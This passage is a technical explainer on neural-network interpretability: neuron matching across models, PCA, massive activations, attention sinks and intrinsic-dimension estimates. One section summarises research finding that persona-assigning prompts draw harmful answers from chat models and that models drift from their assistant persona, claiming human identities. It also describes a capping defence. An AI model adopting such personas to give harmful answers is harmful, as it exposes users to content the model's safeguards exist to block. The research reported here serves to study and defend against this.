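Suppose a neuron in network 1 responds to Canada, and network 2 has just two neurons, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If one of them has the same activations as the Canada neuron, the best correlation is 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees replaces the neurons with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. This lowers the best correlation to 0.71, so the excess is 0.29. If network 2 had instead spread Canada evenly over both neurons, the best correlation would be 0.71 before the rotation and 1 after it. The excess would be −0.29, correctly showing that neither neuron alone matches the Canada neuron.

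The baseline is biased low for neurons that fire rarely, which makes it easier for them to reach a high excess correlation. A mixture of thousands of neurons tends towards a normal distribution, and a binary neuron that is on for 1% of tokens cannot correlate above 0.27 with any normally distributed variable.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium from different random starting weights, then compared one network of each size with the other four of that size. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The researchers called these neurons universal, though they acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small but only 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family with the same number of neurons. The difference between the two GPT-2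 sizes is therefore not clear evidence that universal neurons become rarer as networks grow.

Neurons with a good match in one network usually had a good match in the others. The difference between a neuron's best correlation in the most similar network and in the least similar one averaged 0.049 overall and 0.105 for universal neurons. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths, which suggests that neurons specialise by layer.

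Besides high skew and kurtosis, universal neurons have large weights and a strongly negative bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. The bias keeps the sum below zero on most tokens, so the neuron is rarely active. Training penalised large weights, so neurons that kept them were probably useful. The low firing rates may partly be an artifact of the rotation baseline.

To find out what universal neurons respond to, the researchers wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example according to whether it contains a digit. A neuron's score is the share of its variance that the label accounts for:

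score = 1 − [(1 − β) × variance on "no" tokens + β × variance on "yes" tokens] / total variance

Here β is the share of "yes" tokens. Suppose a label fits 2% of tokens, so β is 0.02, and a neuron has the value 10 on half of those tokens and 0 everywhere else. Its variance is 25 on the "yes" tokens, 0 on the "no" tokens and 0.99 overall. The score is 1 − (0.02 × 25)/0.99, or about 0.49.

These tests and some manual inspection produced a few families of neurons (layers count from 0):

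| Family | Responds to | Where or how common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet | One letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Most often layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The position in the text, whatever the token | Layers 0 to 2 |
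| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and the like | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Canada | A large number |

Many universal neurons have nearly the same activations as other neurons in the same network, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Few of them also have duplicate weights, so they may respond differently to rarer inputs.

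Activations show what a neuron responds to but not what it does, so Gurnee and colleagues also examined output weights. Multiplying these by the model's final matrix gives an estimate of how the neuron changes the score of each possible next token. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers had a clear effect on these scores. Some raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as numbers between 1700 and 2050. Others lower the scores of such a set, or raise the scores of part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest. Neurons that raise scores become more common from about the middle of the network, but neurons that lower scores outnumber them in the final layers. This pattern appeared in all five GPT-2 medium networks and largely held in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

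Researchers selected some neurons by their weights instead of by matching, then tested them by intervening on them. One neuron in the last layer has large output weights but almost no direct effect on the scores. Fixing its activation at higher values made the residual stream grow, and the rescaling step before the final matrix then squeezed the scores together. The model's predictions became less certain, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. A neuron with nearly opposite output weights made the predictions more certain. Another neuron increases the attention that a head in the next layer gives to the first token, which reduces the head's output.

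### When universal neurons appear in training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* follows five GPT-2 small networks through training, using 5 million tokens of text. The share of universal neurons was 4.74% after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and more than 90% in the last two layers. Most of these neurons were already universal at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the study cannot show how they form.

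Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, especially when they were in the first layer. According to the paper, removing all the other neurons made very little difference. This would mean that about 94% of the neurons contribute almost nothing, which is hard to believe, so the control needs replication.

### Rosetta Neurons and network size

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models from different families, with up to about 30 billion parameters. The families tokenize text differently, so the researchers averaged activations over spans of text whose boundaries both models share. They called two neurons Rosetta Neurons only if each was the other's best match.

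Requiring matches to be mutual prevents one neuron from being matched to many others, but it does not require a high correlation. It therefore finds many more matches than a threshold on excess correlation. Two Pythia-160M networks had 3,156 mutual matches, while the threshold that Gurnee and colleagues used selects only about 460 neurons in that model.

The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons:

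matches = c × neurons^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models. At an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches (10^0.6), so the share of neurons with a match falls to 40% of what it was. It would fall to 32% at an exponent of 0.5 and to 50% at 0.7.

Model size usually changes along with other things, such as the training data. Dravid and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of Pythia networks that differed only in their random seed, with the same amount of training at every size. The exponent was 0.68:

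| Model | Neurons | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The power laws fit with an R² of about 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, so other smooth curves might fit about as well.

The Pythia experiment also covers the beginning of training. The two 410M networks had 106 matches before training and 9,770 after 2 billion tokens. The number dropped to 3,787 after 21 billion tokens and stayed between 5,100 and 5,200 from 52 billion onward. Apparently, many neurons that matched early in training later diverged.

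Mutual matching needs a null model, because mutual matches can occur by chance. Suppose two networks have N neurons each and the N² correlations between them are independent random numbers. Each correlation has a 1 in 2N − 1 chance of being the highest in both its row and its column of the correlation matrix, so about half of all neurons would have a mutual match.

Dravid and colleagues used two controls. In the first, untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. In the second, they shuffled the positions in one trained network's recording so that its activations no longer lined up with the other network's. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, far fewer than half, presumably because a few unusual neurons became the best match for many others.

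The controls show that the matches depend on training and on responses to the same text. Neither control includes a rotation, so they do not test whether individual neurons match better than random mixtures of neurons would.

### A model of limited capacity

To explain the falling share, Dravid and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which features compete for neurons. They assume superposition and rank the features by importance. The importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^−β, where β is greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score s, which compares its contribution to the variance of its cleanest neuron with the contribution of everything else. The model assumes that training finds the scores that maximise

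sum of r^−β × log(1 + s)

while the scores add up to no more than a fixed multiple of the number of neurons, N. Because of the logarithm, separating a poorly isolated feature from the others is worth more than further cleaning up an already clean one.

At the best allocation, a little extra isolation is worth the same for every feature that receives any, so r^−β/(1 + s) is constant. This gives

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

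for features up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero for the rest. The scores add up to a total that grows roughly as r₀^β. Since the total is proportional to N, the cutoff r₀ grows as N^(1/β).

If two networks isolate a feature equally well and the interference in each is independent, the correlation between their cleanest neurons for that feature is s/(1 + s), where s is the feature's score. A score of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 9 gives 0.9. If every feature above some fixed score counts as a match, the number of matches also grows as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67.

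The exponents alone are weak evidence for this model, since it can produce any exponent below 1 with a suitable β. A stronger test is its prediction that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the rest become more mixed. The measurements mostly support this. In larger language models, matched neurons had more concentrated effects on a small set of possible next tokens, whereas unmatched neurons showed little concentration at any size. For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly shared a single visual feature. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for unmatched ones.

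A matched neuron can be highly selective. Dravid and colleagues used one from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in six programming languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy and completeness. An unmatched neuron whose strongest examples also suggested JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection.

### Neurons without a match

An unmatched neuron may still have a clear meaning, since another network may divide the subject differently or represent it with a combination of neurons. Comparisons of whole layers can detect such combinations. If larger networks divide subjects more finely, as Cammarata argues, their divisions can also differ in more ways, so the share of neurons with matches could fall even without superposition. But this would not explain why unmatched vision neurons looked less coherent in larger models.

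Requiring mutual matches can also exclude neurons that have near duplicates. If one network has three neurons for a word and the other has only one, at most one of the three can have a mutual match. Dravid and colleagues tested a looser rule that accepts several near neighbours. They found more matches, but the exponent stayed in a similar range.

Unmatched neurons can also be important. Dravid and colleagues removed 2,672 matched neurons from the 36,864 in Pythia-160M, and the model's predictions became much worse. Removing the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers worsened them less. This suggests that matched neurons matter more on average, but not that the model would work without the other 34,192.

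## Principal components and the few very large values that dominate them

Studying neurons one at a time or in pairs misses patterns that a network spreads over many units. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses all the columns of the activation matrix together to find the directions along which the data vary most. In language models, the first of these directions often reflects a few extremely large values at one or two positions in the text. Analysts have to deal with these values before they can learn much from the rest of the data.

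### The method step by step

PCA first centres every column. It then computes the covariance matrix, a square table of the covariances between every pair of columns, with the variances on the diagonal. If the centred activation matrix X has n rows, the covariance matrix is C = XᵀX/n.

Next, we find the eigenvectors of C. An eigenvector is a direction v that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv, where the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are perpendicular to one another, and each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector. The principal components PC1, PC2 and so on are the eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The ordered list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

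Suppose two units each have a variance of 3, and their covariance is 1. A direction at angle θ gives the units the weights cos θ and sin θ, and the variance along it is

3 cos²θ + 3 sin²θ + 2 sin θ cos θ = 3 + sin 2θ.

The variance is largest at 45 degrees, where it is 4, and smallest at −45 degrees, where it is 2. PC1 is therefore 0.71 times the sum of the two units, and PC2 is 0.71 times their difference. The eigenvalues, 4 and 2, add up to the same total variance as before, 6, so PC1 accounts for 67% of it and PC2 for 33%.

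The effective dimension, also known as the participation ratio, summarises how evenly the variance is spread:

effective dimension = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

In the example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 2, so the participation ratio is (4 + 2)² / (16 + 4) = 1.8. It would be 2 if the eigenvalues were equal and 1 if only one of them were nonzero.

Other measures of dimension can give very different values. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the singular values (here proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues). For the two units, it is 1.97. The differences are larger in real data. Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, analysed a small recurrent model whose state has 2,496 units. The participation ratio was 398, but it took 1,131 components to reach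 90% of the variance and 2,099 to reach 99%. Describing activations as "low-dimensional" therefore means little unless the measure is given.

### What noise looks like

Even random numbers have a PC1. In a limited sample, some directions vary more than others by chance, and PCA finds the most extreme one. Random matrix theory predicts how large these chance differences can get. Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, applies one of its standard results, the Marchenko–Pastur law, to activations. Suppose a large table has n rows and p columns of independent noise with variance σ², and let c = p/n. If there are at least as many rows as columns, the eigenvalues will lie approximately between

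σ²(1 − √c)² and σ²(1 + √c)².

With 1,000 units, 4,000 tokens and a variance of 1 in every unit, the ratio of units to tokens, c, is 0.25 and the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25. PC1 appears to have nine times the variance of the last component, although the true variance is the same in all directions. The effective dimension is estimated at about 800 instead of 1,000. With 100 million tokens, the eigenvalues would all be between about 0.994 and 1.006.

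An eigenvalue clearly above the upper limit counts as signal. If one direction in the 4,000-token example has a true variance of 2, its sample eigenvalue will be about 2.5, which is above the limit. But a direction with a true variance below 1 + √c, or 1.5, produces no separate eigenvalue. PCA can therefore miss real but weak structure until the analyst records more tokens.

Activations do not satisfy the law's assumptions. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so chance alone can produce larger eigenvalues than the law predicts. Ettori notes that networks rarely behave like pure noise and treats the law as a reference point. In language models, the most problematic assumption is that every unit has the same variance.

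### Adding one very large unit

Consider what happens when a third unit joins the two in the first example. It has a variance of 10,000 and no correlation with either of them. The eigenvalues are now 10,000, 4 and 2. PC1 is simply the third unit, and it holds 10,000/10,006, or 99.94%, of the variance. The effective dimension is

10,006² / (10,000² + 4² + 2²) = 1.001.

The first two units have not changed, but they now barely appear in the summary. The new eigenvalue would also pass a noise test based on a variance of about 3 per unit, even though the third unit is unrelated to anything else in the table.

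Real language models look much like this. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan measured, PC1 accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance. A unit can have a variance close to 10,000 even if it is rarely large. If its value is 1,000 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the others, its mean is 10 and its variance is 9,900.

### Massive activations

Values like these are called massive activations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) defined them as values that exceed 100 in size and are at least 1,000 times the median for their layer. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites this definition and adds that the thresholds do not carry over to smaller models, which show the same pattern at lower values.

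In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report that the very large values appear in a few units of the residual stream, at a few token positions, and only in the intermediate layers. The affected units become large together and in nearly fixed proportions, so almost all of their variance lies along a single direction and one principal component can capture it.

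Massive activations almost always occur at the first token of a text or at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. The first token's position matters far more than its identity. Sun and colleagues tested the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models and found that 98.4 to 99.9% of tokens produced massive activations when they came first, but rarely did so later in a text.

In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward part of the second block writes the large values into the residual stream. They stay there because the next blocks add comparatively little to those units. The 31st of the 32 blocks then adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which cancels them. Shi, Wang and colleagues similarly trace massive activations to one layer in each model they studied in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, where both the normalisation step and the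 feed-forward part amplify the first token much more than the others.

The feed-forward part can produce such large values because its neurons multiply two weighted sums, one of which, the gate sum, first passes through a nonlinearity. In the neurons responsible, the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction and the nonlinearity hardly changes the gate sum, so the activation is roughly proportional to the square of the input's component along that direction. Most tokens have almost no component along it, but a token whose component is ten times larger than another's gets an activation about a hundred times larger.

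The first token reliably develops very large values because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, and training can shape this transformation to point the token's activation vector in the direction that produces those values. Delimiters reach a similar state by attending mostly to themselves in the early layers.

However, massive activations can appear without this type of neuron. Sun and colleagues found them in models they had trained with simpler feed-forward parts, and in one with no feed-forward parts. In the models without any nonlinearity in the feed-forward part, the activations were much smaller and built up over several layers.

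A network could compute exactly the same function with its residual stream rotated, so the function alone does not explain why single units stand out. McClendon and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that the cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Their own measurements fit this explanation. The raw gradients that maintained the large units were too weak to offset weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, but they were strong enough after Adam rescaled them.

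Which units become large depends on the random seed. In three training runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds, the three largest units were 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first run, the leading units had settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

Weight decay also limits how large the values get. McClendon and colleagues found that, across a range of settings, the peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would halve the peak. Sun and colleagues measured a largest activation of 3,818 in their standard 7-billion-parameter model and 12,275 in one trained without weight decay.

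### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must add up to one even when none of the tokens is useful. Heads often put most of the weight on one uninformative token, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token. Massive activations tend to occur on the same tokens.

Normalisation connects the two. Before each part of a block, many recent models rescale a token's vector h to a standard length:

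normalised h = √d × h / (length of h),

where d is the number of units. Suppose d is 4,096, one unit has the value 1,000 and all the others have values of about 1. The length is about 1,002, so the large unit becomes 64 and the others shrink to 0.06. In an ordinary token, whose values are all about 1, they would stay at about 1. Normalisation therefore removes nearly everything that distinguishes one token with massive activations from another, and leaves almost the same vector each time.

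An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each token it can attend to. The closer the match, the more weight that token gets. Tokens with massive activations all have nearly the same vector after normalisation, so they also have nearly the same key in every text. A head can therefore learn queries that match this key by default, so that it attends elsewhere only when another token's key matches better.

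Sun and colleagues tested whether attention sinks and massive activations depend on each other by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens, and changing one part of the design or training at a time. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are, and perplexity measures prediction error, so lower perplexity is better.

| Change | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
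|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each part's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Attention gates controlled by the current token's vector | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Attention heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 291 | 4.1% | 11.3 |

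The two changes to normalisation nearly eliminated massive activations but left the sinks in place. Leaving early positions out of the training loss greatly reduced the sinks but made the activations ten times as large. Each can therefore persist when the other is much weaker. Adding gates that could turn down a head's output removed most of both, which suggests that sinks normally serve to reduce that output. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two occur together because of the standard architecture, and that a model can predict text just as well without either.

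That conclusion applies to models trained with the change from the start. A finished model may have come to rely on its massive activations, which Li (2026) tested in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*. In Llama-3-8B, Li fixed the three units with the largest values (788, 1384 and 4062) at zero or at their median for the layer, throughout the residual stream. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while each token's attention to itself and to the token before it hardly changed. The freed attention spread over many tokens, raising the entropy of the attention weights from 1.37 to 3.84, equivalent to going from an even split over about 4 tokens to one over about 47. Fixing three random units had almost no effect.

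The same intervention did not remove the sinks in two other models. Attention to the first token went from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410M. Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama uses the rescaling described above, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia use an older form of normalisation. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in size and training data. Li also changed only the top three units, so other units could have sustained the sinks.

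All three models became very poor at predicting text, with losses rising from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1. The highest loss is worse than the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The Llama result comes from eight text sequences and a drastic intervention. Still, general damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only attention to the first token collapsed.

Researchers agree less on why training produces massive activations. McClendon and colleagues build on a proposal that these activations protect the sink token during training. Many later positions attend to this token, so it receives a large combined gradient, and normalisation weakens that gradient in proportion to the overall size of the token's activations. When McClendon and colleagues removed large units one at a time, the gradient changed about as predicted. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally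 Robust* (2026) tested another idea, that massive activations arise because the residual stream has no protected place to store a stable signal. Its modified transformer had a second stream that later layers could add to but not erase, and massive activations still appeared.

### Cosine similarity and the remedies

Massive activations distort more than PCA. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two vectors, multiplies their matching entries, adds up the products and divides by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Suppose two tokens have the values (100, 1, 2) and (100, −1, −2). On the last two units they are exact opposites, with a similarity of −1. With the first unit included, the similarity is

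(10,000 − 1 − 4) / (10,000 + 1 + 4) = 0.999.

Delisle and Tan cite a 2021 study by Timkey and van Schijndel in which a few "rogue dimensions" dominated cosine similarity. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of certain tokens varied before the tokens acquired massive activations, but had cosine similarities close to 1 with one another afterwards.

An offset shared by all tokens has a similar effect but is easier to fix. In Wang's recurrent model, the similarity between two states of the same text levelled off at about 0.65, even when they were 1,500 tokens apart. The offset alone can explain this plateau, which could be mistaken for a very long memory. The average state has a length of 107 and a typical state has a length of 132, so two states with nothing in common except the average would have a similarity of 107²/132², or 0.66. After Wang subtracted each text's mean,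 the similarity was 0.31 for neighbouring tokens and about 0 for tokens 256 apart.

Centring does not help much with massive activations, because they are rare. If a unit's activation is 1,000 on one token in a hundred and its mean is 10, subtracting the mean still leaves 990 on those tokens.

The simplest fix is to drop the first position of each text, but this fails for some models, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, possibly because of delimiters. McClendon and colleagues instead look for the position with the largest values in each model. Another option is to drop tokens with unusually long vectors. In Qwen models, Delisle and Tan excluded tokens whose vectors were more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens at the early and middle layers they tested, and PC1 then no longer dominated their error measure. But dropping tokens also leaves them out of the analysis.

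Standardising keeps every token. In the three-unit example, the eigenvalues become 1.33, 1 and 0.67, and the effective dimension rises from 1.001 to 2.8. Standardising also works when several large units move together. Three perfectly correlated units have a joint eigenvalue of 3 after standardising, which is only 0.07% of the total variance in a residual stream of 4,096 units. However, standardising also changes every other component.

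Removing PC1 is more targeted. The analyst subtracts from each token's vector x its component along the unit-length direction v of PC1:

x − (v · x)v

In the example, this leaves the eigenvalues 4 and 2 and the original effective dimension of 1.8. Because massive activations keep nearly fixed proportions to one another, removing one direction usually removes most of them. But the analyst must first check that PC1 consists of a few units with huge values on a few tokens, since in other data it may be the most interesting component. Large variance alone does not show whether to remove PC1, because variance is a poor guide to how much a direction affects the output, as *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) argues.

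Removing PC1 after this check seems the best of these options for reading a spectrum, because it keeps all the tokens and leaves the other components unchanged.

### When a component has a meaning

Even without massive activations, a principal component need not correspond to a recognisable property of the input. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, using artificial edge detectors known to differ in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but not angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be perpendicular, recovered all three. In the first layer of InceptionV1, PCA found five of the seven properties the researchers expected, and independent component analysis found all seven. The researchers judged the matches by eye and warn that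 people tend to see what they expect.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide a more successful example. They studied the personas that chat models can adopt, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote instructions for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role with five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that were not. They then averaged the residual stream of a middle layer over all the tokens in the remaining answers.

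Each row of their table therefore represents a role instead of a token. There are 377 to 463 rows per model because some roles had separate averages for full and partial role-play. The averages leave out the most common location of massive activations, the first token of the text, because it is never part of an answer.

Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance between roles. Chance is unlikely to explain such a small number, since pure noise with about 400 rows and thousands of columns would require more than 200 components to reach 70%. These components describe differences between personas, but they accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variance in 18,777 ordinary chat responses, so they leave out a large part of what the models represent.

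PC1 had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The models' normal assistant persona was close to the second end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine components, it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end. The order of the roles along PC1 was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The order was less similar on PC2, where the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and the others.

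A principal component depends on the data it is computed from. Claude Sonnet 4 helped draw up the list of roles, and a list without ghosts and bards might have produced a different PC1. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 character traits and again found a first component with assistant-like traits such as calm and methodical at one end and traits such as flippant and bitter at the other. They also report nearly identical components in the version of Gemma from before chat training. However, they fed this version answers written by the chat model, which already contain the personas, and this weakens the evidence that the axis predates chat training.

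For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis instead of PC1. They defined this axis as the average activation of the normal assistant minus the average over the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in the middle layer of all three models.

The researchers tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the models were writing. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim a human or other identity, and strong pushes made some models write in a mystical style. The researchers also tested prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. These prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time without intervention, and significantly less often when the model was pushed towards the assistant end.

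A model's position along the axis can also change during a conversation. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In a separate experiment, a model's position after its first answer correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it then gave harmful answers. The role also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

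To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ for a token's position along the axis. If h is the token's vector and v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and a token's position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and moves the token to 5. A token already at 7 stays there. The researchers applied the rule to 8 layers of Qwen and 16 layers of Llama, with τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-play data. Harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

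In these interventions, PC1 worked about as well as the difference in averages. But Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference when repeating the work on another model, because PC1 isn't guaranteed to be the Assistant Axis there.

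## Curved shapes and the number of dimensions

Principal components are straight directions, but activations can lie along curves. Suppose two units have the values cos t and sin t, where t is the time of year expressed as an angle. Over a year, the points form a circle. Each unit has variance 0.5 and their covariance is 0, so PCA finds two equally important components, and the effective dimension from the covariance spectrum is 2. Yet a single number, t, determines both values, so the data have only one degree of freedom. Researchers call the number of degrees of freedom the intrinsic dimension. A curve can bend through more directions without changing its intrinsic dimension. If eight more units have the values cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 5t, sin 5t, PCA finds ten equal components, but the intrinsic dimension is still 1.

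### Counting dimensions from two neighbours

A small enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so many estimators of intrinsic dimension look only at nearby points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d’Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses only two distances for each point, r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.

In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. If the points are evenly spread, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. The chance that r₂ is more than m times r₁ is therefore the relative volume of a ball with a radius m times smaller, or m^−d. It follows that the natural logarithm of r₂/r₁ averages 1/d, so

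d = 1 / average of log(r₂/r₁).

An average logarithm of 0.1 means ten dimensions, with the second neighbour typically about 10% farther away than the first, while an average of 1 means one dimension, with the second neighbour typically 2.7 times as far away. Facco and colleagues fitted a line to the ratios instead of averaging their logarithms, and estimated 2.01 dimensions for 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

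The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant out to the second neighbour and treats the ratios as independent. Outliers violate the first assumption. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, the estimate was 6 dimensions with all the points and 22 without the 10% that had the largest ratios.

Noise usually raises the estimated dimension. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, placed 5,000 points along a spiral, which has one dimension, and added noise to all three coordinates. The two-neighbour estimate was 2.99, because the closest points differed mainly by noise. Their estimator, Gride, which can use more distant neighbours, gave 2.70 with the 100th and 200th neighbours, 1.56 with the 250th and 500th, and 1.00 with the 750th and 1,500th. Collecting more data makes the effect of noise worse, since neighbours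 get closer together. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant.

In high dimensions, having too few points makes estimates too low, because even the nearest neighbours are far away. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that, for common estimators, this error grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Researchers therefore often treat their estimates as lower bounds, although noise can make them too high.

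### The peak in the middle layers

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied Gride to five language models with 4,096 residual-stream units. They recorded activations at the last token of 20-token passages, in batches of 10,000. The estimated number of dimensions was only in the tens and peaked in the middle of the network, between about layers 7 and 20 of 32 in most models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 dimensions in six models, even though the number of units ranged from 768 to 2,048.

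When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the estimates stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, the peak grew during training. Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations. Around the start of the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering superficial properties such as sentence length. During the peak, they reached or came close to their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and implausible sentences. Cheng and colleagues infer that the model first completes an abstract analysis of the text in these layers. They also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error. But the correlation is based on 15 combinations of only five models and three text collections, and they did not intervene on the layers.

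The estimates also depend on grammar. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences that join clauses with "and" to sentences that nest the same clauses with "that". In all six models, the nested sentences had a higher dimension from around the peak onward. Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") started out with a higher dimension than those with a clause at the end, but the difference disappeared or reversed after the peak.

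Other comparisons are less reliable. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) reports that nouns had a much higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the 10,000 nouns included more than 2,600 different words, while the 10,000 prepositions included only about 43. With 25 words of each kind and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

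This happens because activations for the same word cluster together. The estimator used neighbours up to the 128th. Each preposition had about 230 examples on average, so those neighbours could all be the same word in other contexts. Each noun had only about four examples, so nearly all its neighbours were other nouns. The estimate for prepositions therefore mostly measured variation within a word, while the estimate for nouns measured variation between words. Osman and colleagues show that the change begins when the number of examples per word equals the number of neighbours, which happens here at about 78 different words. The sentences with "and" and "that" largely avoid this problem because they contain almost the same words.

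Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. They prove that a layer cannot increase the true intrinsic dimension if it is Lipschitz, meaning that the difference between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. Nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz, so the rise towards the peak cannot be a rise in the true intrinsic dimension.

However, the "true" dimension is defined in the limit of ever smaller neighbourhoods. There are only finitely many 20-token passages, so strictly speaking their activations are isolated points with a dimension of zero in every layer. Estimates from 10,000 passages describe a much coarser scale, and a layer can raise them by amplifying differences that were previously too small to affect the estimate. The peak is a repeatable feature of the distances between activations, but a peak of 20 does not show that the model represents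 20 independent variables.

### Circles for weekdays and months

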